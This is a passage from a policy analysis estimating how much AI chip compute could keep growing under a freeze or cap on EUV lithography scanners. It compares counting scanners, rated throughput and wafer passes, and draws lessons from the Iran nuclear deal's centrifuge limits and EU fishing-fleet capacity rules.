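A freeze would make the least difference in its first year. The 32 scanners already shipped would enter production either way. Even without a freeze, only about half of the 85 planned for 2027 would be in production by the end of that year, because of the six-month delay before a new scanner enters production. After that, the frozen fleet would fall further behind every year. After eight years, AI compute under a freeze would be about 7.5 years behind if the low assumptions hold both with and without a freeze, and about 4.5 years behind if the high ones do.

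ASML may deliver more than this. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. If deliveries kept growing after 2028, the delay would be longer.

Shortages elsewhere could keep chipmakers from fully using the new scanners, in which case a freeze would reduce output by less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that about 700 scanners could produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI data centres from 2026 to 2031. The calculation here gives a similar total, about 810 gigawatts, if ASML's plans go ahead and every pass goes to AI. But because of limits such as memory supply, Europe 2031 expects the world's AI capacity to grow only from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031.

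Making the additional 340 gigawatts would take 42% of the passes available with planned deliveries. A fleet frozen at the end of 2026 could make about 540 gigawatts over the same period if used only for AI, so the same growth would take 63% of its passes. If AI companies could obtain that share, along with enough memory, a freeze might not reduce AI capacity by 2031, but it would leave fewer chips for phones, computers and other products.

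Haubert's Enverus study gives a much lower forecast of 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. At Patel's 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, 30% of the passes available in 2030 would supply nearly 80 gigawatts if scanners are delivered as planned. The study may count only the chips' own power, or assume far more passes per gigawatt. If neither is true, its base case looks too low, since Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

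### Would scarcity speed up productivity work?

A freeze would make each pass more valuable, so companies might find improvements faster than in the past. ASML's sales of service and upgrades support this. They rose by 26.2% in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and in July 2026 the company expected them to grow by more than 30% for the year. Finance chief Roger Dassen said that customers will take "whatever they can do" to get higher productivity.

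In response to shortages, ASML also plans to cut the time it takes to build and test an EUV scanner from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If it succeeds, ASML could build about 40% more machines in the same assembly space. Under a freeze, it could move many of the people behind such improvements to upgrading existing scanners. Chipmakers would have more reason to try methods they have been slow to adopt, such as pattern shaping and directed self-assembly. SemiAnalysis reports growing interest in both, and Tokyo Electron now sells a pattern-shaping machine that competes with Applied Materials' machine.

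A freeze may not speed up scanner upgrades much, because scanners are already scarce and ASML's customers have strong reasons to buy every upgrade they can. Even with that demand, ASML does not expect scanners to reach 330 wafers per hour until 2031. More money cannot easily shorten the years of testing that droplet generators and mirrors need.

A freeze could also slow this work by ending sales of new EUV scanners, which pay for much of it. The scanners brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, or 48% of ASML's revenue from new systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Many upgrades also begin as parts for new models. Suppliers such as Zeiss would have less reason to develop better optics if they could sell them only for a shrinking number of old machines.

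A freeze would also block new scanner models, which have been an important source of past gains. In 2025, ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of new scanners, because each NXE:3800E was more productive (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the second quarter).

Scarcity would probably lead companies to make upgrades, resist changes and scheduling improvements sooner, since they already know how to do these. It is less likely to speed up new hardware. Making the known improvements sooner would have a limited effect. If every gain in the central case arrived by year three instead of year eight, passes in year three would reach 150 instead of 137. Scarcity would matter more if it led ASML to develop a major retrofit for the NXE:3600D, the most common model in the fleet.

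### The inputs that matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The central result for AI compute after eight years is 262.

| Input | With its low value | With its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 208 | 380 |
| Scanner upgrades | 233 | 288 |
| Scanners lost per year | 223 | 273 |
| EUV passes per wafer | 243 | 291 |
| Resist dose | 240 | 288 |
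| Chiplets | 238 | 274 |
| Fuller use of scanners | 250 | 274 |
| Yield | 255 | 267 |

Chip design matters most because its gains compound every year and do not depend on the scanners. The result also depends on how compute is measured. Measured with 8-bit numbers, compute per EUV pass grew 34% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, AI compute in the central case would grow about 18-fold in eight years, but Nvidia cannot keep giving more of each chip to 8-bit circuits indefinitely.

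Two possibilities outside the table could matter more than most of its inputs. Raising AI's share of passes from 30% to 60% would double the result to about 520. If ASML stopped supplying parts and service, output could fall by a third or more within about three years. That loss would more than offset the central case's growth in passes over the same period, leaving output below its starting level.

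## What a cap should count

In the central estimate, a fleet of EUV scanners with no new machines still increases its yearly output of AI compute to about 2.6 times the starting level in eight years. This weakens the case for capping scanners, which assumes that a limit on machines also limits AI compute. Governments could set a tighter limit by capping the fleet's total rated throughput or the number of wafer passes it completes. Both quantities are harder to measure than the number of scanners, and neither cap would stop chipmakers from getting more compute out of each pass.

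### Where the argument for a scanner cap fails

The argument depends on six premises. The growth figures in the table are central estimates for the eight years after a delivery freeze.

| Premise | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers need EUV scanners to make AI chips | Mostly. They can make weaker chips with DUV |
| Governments can limit the number of scanners | Yes, because only ASML makes them |
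| The same scanners always complete the same number of passes | No. Passes grow by 42% |
| The same number of passes always makes the same number of wafers | No. Each wafer needs 18.5 passes instead of 20 |
| AI chips always get the same share of passes | No. Their share could double from 30% to 60% |
| A wafer always provides the same amount of compute | No. Compute per wafer grows by 70% |

China is the main exception to the need for EUV. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China and that Huawei produces only a fraction as many chips as the US-led industry. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose main customer is Huawei, is buying older DUV immersion scanners and adapting them to more advanced work. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC and SMIC have both reached 7 nanometres without EUV. A cap on EUV scanners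 therefore limits the newest processes more than it limits AI chips in general.

Control over the number of scanners looks secure for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous AI systems come to need much less compute, since a smaller, simpler factory might then be enough.

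The other four premises fail, but a scanner cap would still slow growth, because ASML's planned deliveries would otherwise raise yearly AI compute to 11.6 times its starting level in eight years. Even if all six premises held, the total compute in use would keep growing for a while, because each year's chips add to those already running. If chips stay in use for five years, the total would level off at five years' production.

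### Counting scanners

The scanner count is the number of complete EUV scanners in the countries an agreement covers, whether or not they are running. A cap on this number is looser than a delivery freeze if owners may replace machines they scrap.

A regulator would need a register of each scanner's serial number, location and owner. ASML knows where it shipped each scanner and services most of them on site, and owners know which ones they have moved or shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a chain of custody for AI chips, in which firms document every transfer and storage of components. Such a record would be easier to keep for a few hundred scanners than for AI chips.

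An owner could get around the cap by replacing a slow scanner with a fast one, or by rebuilding an old one piece by piece. It could also report a working scanner as scrapped, then hide or sell it. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the owner destroy a part that is hard to replace, such as the projection optics. Hiding a scanner for long would be difficult anyway, because scanners need regular parts from ASML.

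### Adding up rated throughput

Total rated throughput is the sum of the speeds that all the scanners reach in a standard test:

**total rated throughput = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ**

Here R is the number of wafers one scanner processes per hour in ASML's rating test with a clean collector, and n is the number of scanners. This cap limits how fast the fleet could run under test conditions, but not the hours the scanners run or the speed they reach in production.

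ASML holds most of the data on scanner speed, since it tests new scanners at its own factory and again at the customer's. Many upgrades are software, so a scanner's rated speed can change later without any visible work on the machine. A regulator would need to retest scanners or check which software they run. ASML could also sell a fast scanner with software that limits its speed, and the owner would then need only a code to unlock its full speed.

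Testing only at 30 mJ/cm² leaves another gap, which owners could use without cheating. Suppose ASML fits an NXE:3600D with a 700-watt source but keeps the old stages, which already move as fast as they can in that test. The scanner's rating would stay the same, even though its throughput on a 60 mJ/cm² layer would rise by 46%. Testing every scanner at 60 mJ/cm² as well would reveal the increase.

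### Counting wafer passes

The third option is to cap the total number of wafer passes that all the scanners complete in a year. A second exposure of the same wafer counts as another pass, even if the wafer never leaves the scanner. But when a High-NA scanner uses two masks that each cover half of the wafer, the two exposures count as one pass.

This cap limits how much work the scanners do, so it covers gains from upgrades, better resists and fuller use. It also requires the most intrusive measurement, because regulators would need year-round records from every scanner. Those records could reveal a chipmaker's output, yields and development work.

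ASML must have had wafer counts for individual scanners, because Maas and colleagues reported how many scanners exposed more than 500,000 wafers in each year. But the count would come from equipment in the owner's factory, and an owner could alter the logs or disconnect a scanner from ASML's monitoring. If the rule exempted test wafers, owners could also label production wafers as tests.

Inspectors could compare the reported passes with purchases of wafers and resist, or with the number of pulses the light source has fired. An NXE:3800E fires roughly 400,000 pulses to expose a wafer at the test dose. The pulse count alone would not settle a dispute, because the same number of pulses could expose one wafer at 60 mJ/cm² or two at 30. *Mechanisms to Verify* also suggests cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees, which would make it harder to keep false records.

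A cap on passes is also the easiest to break by accident or on short notice, because an owner can exceed it just by continuing to run the machines it has. To exceed either of the other two caps, it would have to acquire or change a machine.

### Six hard cases

The table shows how six changes would affect each quantity. The output gains are calculated from the throughput model and the pass counts used for upgrades, resists and nodes.

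| Change | Gain in real output | Scanner count | Total rated throughput | Wafer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software speeds up an NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers per hour | Up to 5% more passes | No change | Up by 10 | Up if the owner uses the extra speed |
| An NXE:3600D gets a 700-watt source in its old frame | 46% more passes on a 60 mJ/cm² layer | No change | No change if the stages limit the test speed | Up |
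| An owner scraps an original NXE:3400B and installs a new NXE:3800E | About twice as many passes | No change | Up by 118 | Up |
| A better resist cuts a layer's dose from 60 to 48 mJ/cm² | 14% more passes on an NXE:3800E | No change | No change | Up |
| A factory adds one High-NA EXE:5200B | One pass can replace about two low-NA passes | Up by 1 | Up by 175, at a different test dose | Up, but by only half as much as the work done |
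| A factory moves from TSMC's first N3 process to N3E | 32% more wafers | No change | No change | No change |

Only the High-NA machine changes the scanner count. Total rated throughput also reflects the software update and the faster replacement. A count of passes reflects everything except the change of node, though it underweights High-NA scanners.

High-NA scanners need special treatment under all three caps. At the EXE:5200B's test dose of 50 mJ/cm², an NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour would expose about 169, slightly fewer than the EXE:5200B's 175. Adding the two ratings would therefore wrongly count the High-NA machine as about 20% slower than the low-NA one. The 175 rating is also open to dispute, since Bits&Chips reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests.

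A cap on passes could count each High-NA pass as two, as ASML does in its planning. This would be too strict for layers that need only one low-NA pass. Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process on both kinds of scanner, so it can move those layers between the two. If a cap covered only low-NA scanners, chipmakers could avoid it by moving work to High-NA scanners. A cap that covered both but weighted them wrongly would give chipmakers a reason to use whichever scanner it undercounted.

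None of the three caps would limit the extra output from switching to a process with fewer scanner passes per wafer, because the scanners do the same amount of work. A regulator could limit that output only by counting wafers or chips.

### One fleet under each cap

A cap binds when it stops owners from doing something they would otherwise do. The table applies each cap to the low-NA fleet estimated for the end of 2026, after owners have installed about half of the known upgrades. Each limit is 20% above the starting value, because negotiators would probably leave some room for growth. Scanners count from the day ASML ships them.

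| Quantity | At the end of 2026 | Cap | When it binds if deliveries stop | When it binds with planned deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 375 | 450 | Never | After about 11 months |
| Total rated throughput (wafers per hour) | 64,900 | 77,900 | Never | After 7–8 months |
| Wafer passes per year | 180 million | 216 million | After about a year | After about 7 months |

With planned deliveries, the fleet reaches the cap on scanners last because new machines are faster than old ones. Each new NXE:3800E adds 230 wafers per hour, a third more than the fleet's average of 173. The fleet reaches the cap on passes slightly before the cap on ratings, mainly because the ratings already include scanners that shipped before the end of 2026 but have yet to start production.

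If deliveries stop, the number of scanners can only fall. Known upgrades raise total rated throughput, but scanner losses offset some of the gain, so the total peaks only about 5% above its starting level. The cap on passes is then the only one that could make a difference, and whether it does depends on demand and on how well the productivity measures work. In the low case, passes never reach the cap, and they might not in a downturn either.

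A cap on scanners becomes much weaker if owners can replace old machines one for one. Suppose governments capped the fleet at 375 and ASML used its planned production for replacements. Owners could replace all 270 older models with new NXE:3800Es before the end of 2029, raising total rated throughput by 33%. From 2031, they could start replacing the whole fleet with scanners rated at 330 wafers per hour. By mid-2034, the fleet's rated throughput would be 91% higher than at the start. Such a cap would encourage owners to buy the fastest models available and ASML to develop faster ones.

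### Compute per pass would keep growing

Suppose governments capped passes at their starting level of 180 million a year and enforced the cap perfectly. In the central case, AI compute produced per year would still grow by 85% in eight years:

**20 ÷ 18.5 passes per wafer × 1.05 yield × 1.10 chiplets × 1.05⁸ chip design = 1.85**

Output would grow by 20% under the low assumptions and roughly triple under the high ones. If AI's share of passes also doubled from 30% to 60%, the central result would be 3.7 times the starting level.

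To keep AI compute output level in the central case, governments would have to lower the cap on passes by about 7% a year, to 97 million after eight years. These cuts would also apply to chips for phones, computers and other products, even though the cap was meant for AI. Governments would also have to predict improvements in chip design, the least certain of the four factors.

A cap on passes would also encourage chipmakers to do more work with DUV. Moving a Rubin system's N3 chips to N7 would cut its EUV passes by 54% if the N7 chips worked together without losses. A regulator could count advanced DUV exposures too, but then it would have to monitor many more scanners, most of which make ordinary chips.

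A cap on AI chips would limit compute more directly. Inspectors could enforce a maximum number of chips. Alternatively, they could allow factories to make only authorized designs, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. They think this is feasible because TSMC dominates both fabrication and advanced packaging, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

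A cap on total compute would need to specify a number format, because a Rubin processor performs 4 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and up to 50 with 4-bit numbers. A cap on the number of chips would reward companies for making each one larger or faster. Chips are also much easier to hide than scanners. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore suggests monitoring several stages together, including memory production, logic fabrication, packaging and server assembly, as well as EUV scanners.

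### Combining limits

In the central case, adding a ban on speed upgrades to a freeze on scanner deliveries would hold growth in passes to 25% over eight years instead of 42%. Most of the remaining growth would come from finishing installations, using scanners more fully and lowering doses.

A repair can also make a scanner faster, so a list of forbidden parts would make maintenance harder. A simpler approach would be to register each scanner's speed and allow any repair that did not raise it, much like the existing limit on DUV machines in China. An EUV rule would need to cover speeds at several doses, because otherwise owners could fit brighter sources and still pass the test.

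Yield would suffer too. A factory can use a brighter source to expose more wafers or to raise the dose, which reduces random printing errors. With 500 watts instead of 350, an NXE:3600D could raise a layer's dose from 60 to about 86 mJ/cm² without slowing down. A ban on brighter sources would prevent this, as would a limit on speed at each dose, even if the owner had no plans to expose more wafers. As newer nodes need higher doses, factories would have to choose between exposing fewer wafers and accepting more defects.

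**A scanner limit combined with a limit on total rated throughput** would let an owner install a fast new scanner if it scrapped enough old ones, such as two original NXE:3400Bs for one NXE:3800E. Owners could modernize their factories and keep them running for decades, but total output could still rise through better resists and fuller use of the scanners.

A register of scanners would also support a cap on passes, since inspectors need to know where the machines are before they can check the logs. The main drawback is that if test wafers counted towards the cap, chipmakers would have a reason to run fewer experiments, which would slow improvements in yield. They would probably still repeat failed exposures, because repeating one uses a single extra pass, while discarding a wafer after 15 of its 20 passes wastes all 15.

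Some proposals go further and restrict servicing. The American Enterprise Institute recommends controlling lithography tools by their technical performance and restricting the servicing of DUV machines already in China. Halting service for the world's EUV scanners could cut their output by a third or more within about three years. Governments might choose that deliberately, but it would reduce output rather than hold it steady.

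### Centrifuges in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed to limit Iran's production of enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or, at high concentrations, nuclear weapons. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin fast to separate its isotopes. Negotiators measured a centrifuge's capacity in separative work units (SWU) per year.

The number of centrifuges alone would have been a poor limit. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) estimates that the oldest model, the IR-1, produces about 0.8 SWU a year, compared with 4–5 for the IR-2m, 6–10 for the IR-6 and 34–50 for the IR-9. At those rates, 5,060 IR-1s could produce about 4,000 SWU a year, while the same number of IR-6s could produce 30,000–51,000.

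The deal therefore limited both number and type. Under the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, in at most 30 groups, for ten years. It had to put its extra centrifuges into monitored storage and could use them only to replace failed machines of the same type, one for one, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed each failure. Iran could make new IR-1s only once its spares fell to 500, and then no faster than the machines were failing. The deal also restricted tests of better models. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, including some that could not enrich uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

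For later years, the negotiators planned to switch from a fixed model to a measure of capacity. Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) describes a confidential plan for Iran to install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges between years 11 and 13. The number depended on measured performance:

| Measured capacity per centrifuge (SWU a year) | Centrifuges allowed | Total capacity (SWU a year) |
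|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

Between 3.6 and 5 SWU, the plan allowed fewer centrifuges as the performance of each one rose, so total capacity stayed almost the same. Above 5 SWU, the allowed number stopped falling, which gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges spin faster. The plan also called for adjusting the allowed numbers every eight months if measured performance changed. CBS News reported that even without the loophole, Iran could have enriched uranium at more than twice the earlier rate with fewer machines.

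Measuring performance was a problem even for the simplest centrifuge, the IR-1. The Washington Institute cites analysts who said the United States assumed 0.9–1.0 SWU a year per machine while Iran used 0.66. For 5,060 machines, the total is about 3,300 SWU a year with Iran's figure and up to 5,100 with the American one. The deal required the parties to agree on a procedure for measuring performance, and a cap on rated throughput would need one too.

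Storing old machines was also risky. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran would need 12 months to make enough material for a bomb with its permitted centrifuges, but only seven if it reinstalled the IR-2m centrifuges it had in storage. An owner that only switched off its scanners would keep a similar reserve.

The United States left the deal in 2018. By mid-2025, according to Iran Watch, Iran had installed 3,256 IR-6s, fewer machines than the deal's limit of 5,060 but with roughly five to eight times the capacity of the permitted IR-1s. Iran had not let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production since early 2021.

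*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the comparison between lithography and uranium enrichment suggestive but imperfect. Scanners vary much less in capacity than centrifuges do. An NXE:3800E is about twice as fast as an original NXE:3400B, while an IR-9 centrifuge has more than 40 times the capacity of an IR-1. Counting machines is therefore less misleading for scanners, at least until much faster ones arrive. The count is also easier to check, because chipmakers cannot build their own scanners the way Iran built its own centrifuges.

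Replacing scanners with the same type would be harder than it was for Iran's centrifuges. Iran had thousands of spare IR-1 centrifuges, but ASML plans to stop making the NXE:3600D scanner around the end of 2026. A rule for scanners would have to allow a newer model at a reduced speed, or set an exchange rate between old and new models like the one planned for the later years of the Iran nuclear deal.

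The deal also limited the enriched uranium itself. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms, counted as uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its concentration, and a kilogram at a given concentration is equally useful whichever centrifuge made it. Wafers have no equally simple measure, because the compute on each one changes with every new design.

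### Engine power in fishing fleets

Fisheries managers have long tried to protect fish by limiting boats, and owners have responded by making each boat catch more. In 1969, Canada began to restrict salmon fishing licences in British Columbia. By the 1980s, the province's whole commercial fleet had shrunk by 1,000 boats to 6,700, but owners had invested more capital in it, according to Hakai Magazine's *Fishery Closures and the Ghosts of Past Mistakes*. A Canadian fisheries official quoted by openparliament.ca said owners responded to limits on licences and boat length by building bigger, faster and stronger boats and buying better nets.

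Researchers call the gradual improvement in fishing equipment "technological creep". The review *Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that it raises a vessel's ability to catch fish by 3.2% a year on average. At that rate, a fleet of constant size becomes 29% more effective in eight years and twice as effective in 22. Under a delivery freeze, EUV passes grow faster, by a central estimate of about 4.5% a year, and AI compute grows by about 13%.

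The European Union limits the total tonnage and engine power of each member country's fishing fleet, which is closer to a cap on rated throughput. The environmental group Seas At Risk found unused room under these national limits, so they do not always constrain the fleets. Total capacity has fallen, but CINEA's *Study on the European Union's fishing fleet* (2026) finds that this has not fully corrected the imbalance between the fleet and the available fish.

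False ratings are common. In checks on 68 vessels in 14 EU countries, measured engine power exceeded the certified figure 51% of the time, according to Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*. Oceana (2025), a conservation group, examined 50 vessels on Spain's Mediterranean coast with a combined certified power of 14,393 horsepower and put their actual power at 32,980. Some owners had altered devices that limit engine power. The sample included only trawlers and purse seiners, which need powerful engines, so it may not represent the whole fleet. It still shows that a certified total can be far below the real one when nobody checks it regularly.

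This kind of fraud would be harder with EUV scanners because a chipmaker needs ASML for most increases in a scanner's rated speed, while a boat owner can buy an engine from many manufacturers and have a local workshop adjust it. There are also only a few hundred EUV scanners to inspect. But ASML profits from selling upgrades, so a regulator could not rely on the company's ratings alone.

Fishing also has a natural limit that chipmaking lacks. If boats catch too many fish, fewer remain to breed, and later catches fall. Exposing more wafers this year does not reduce the number a factory can expose next year.
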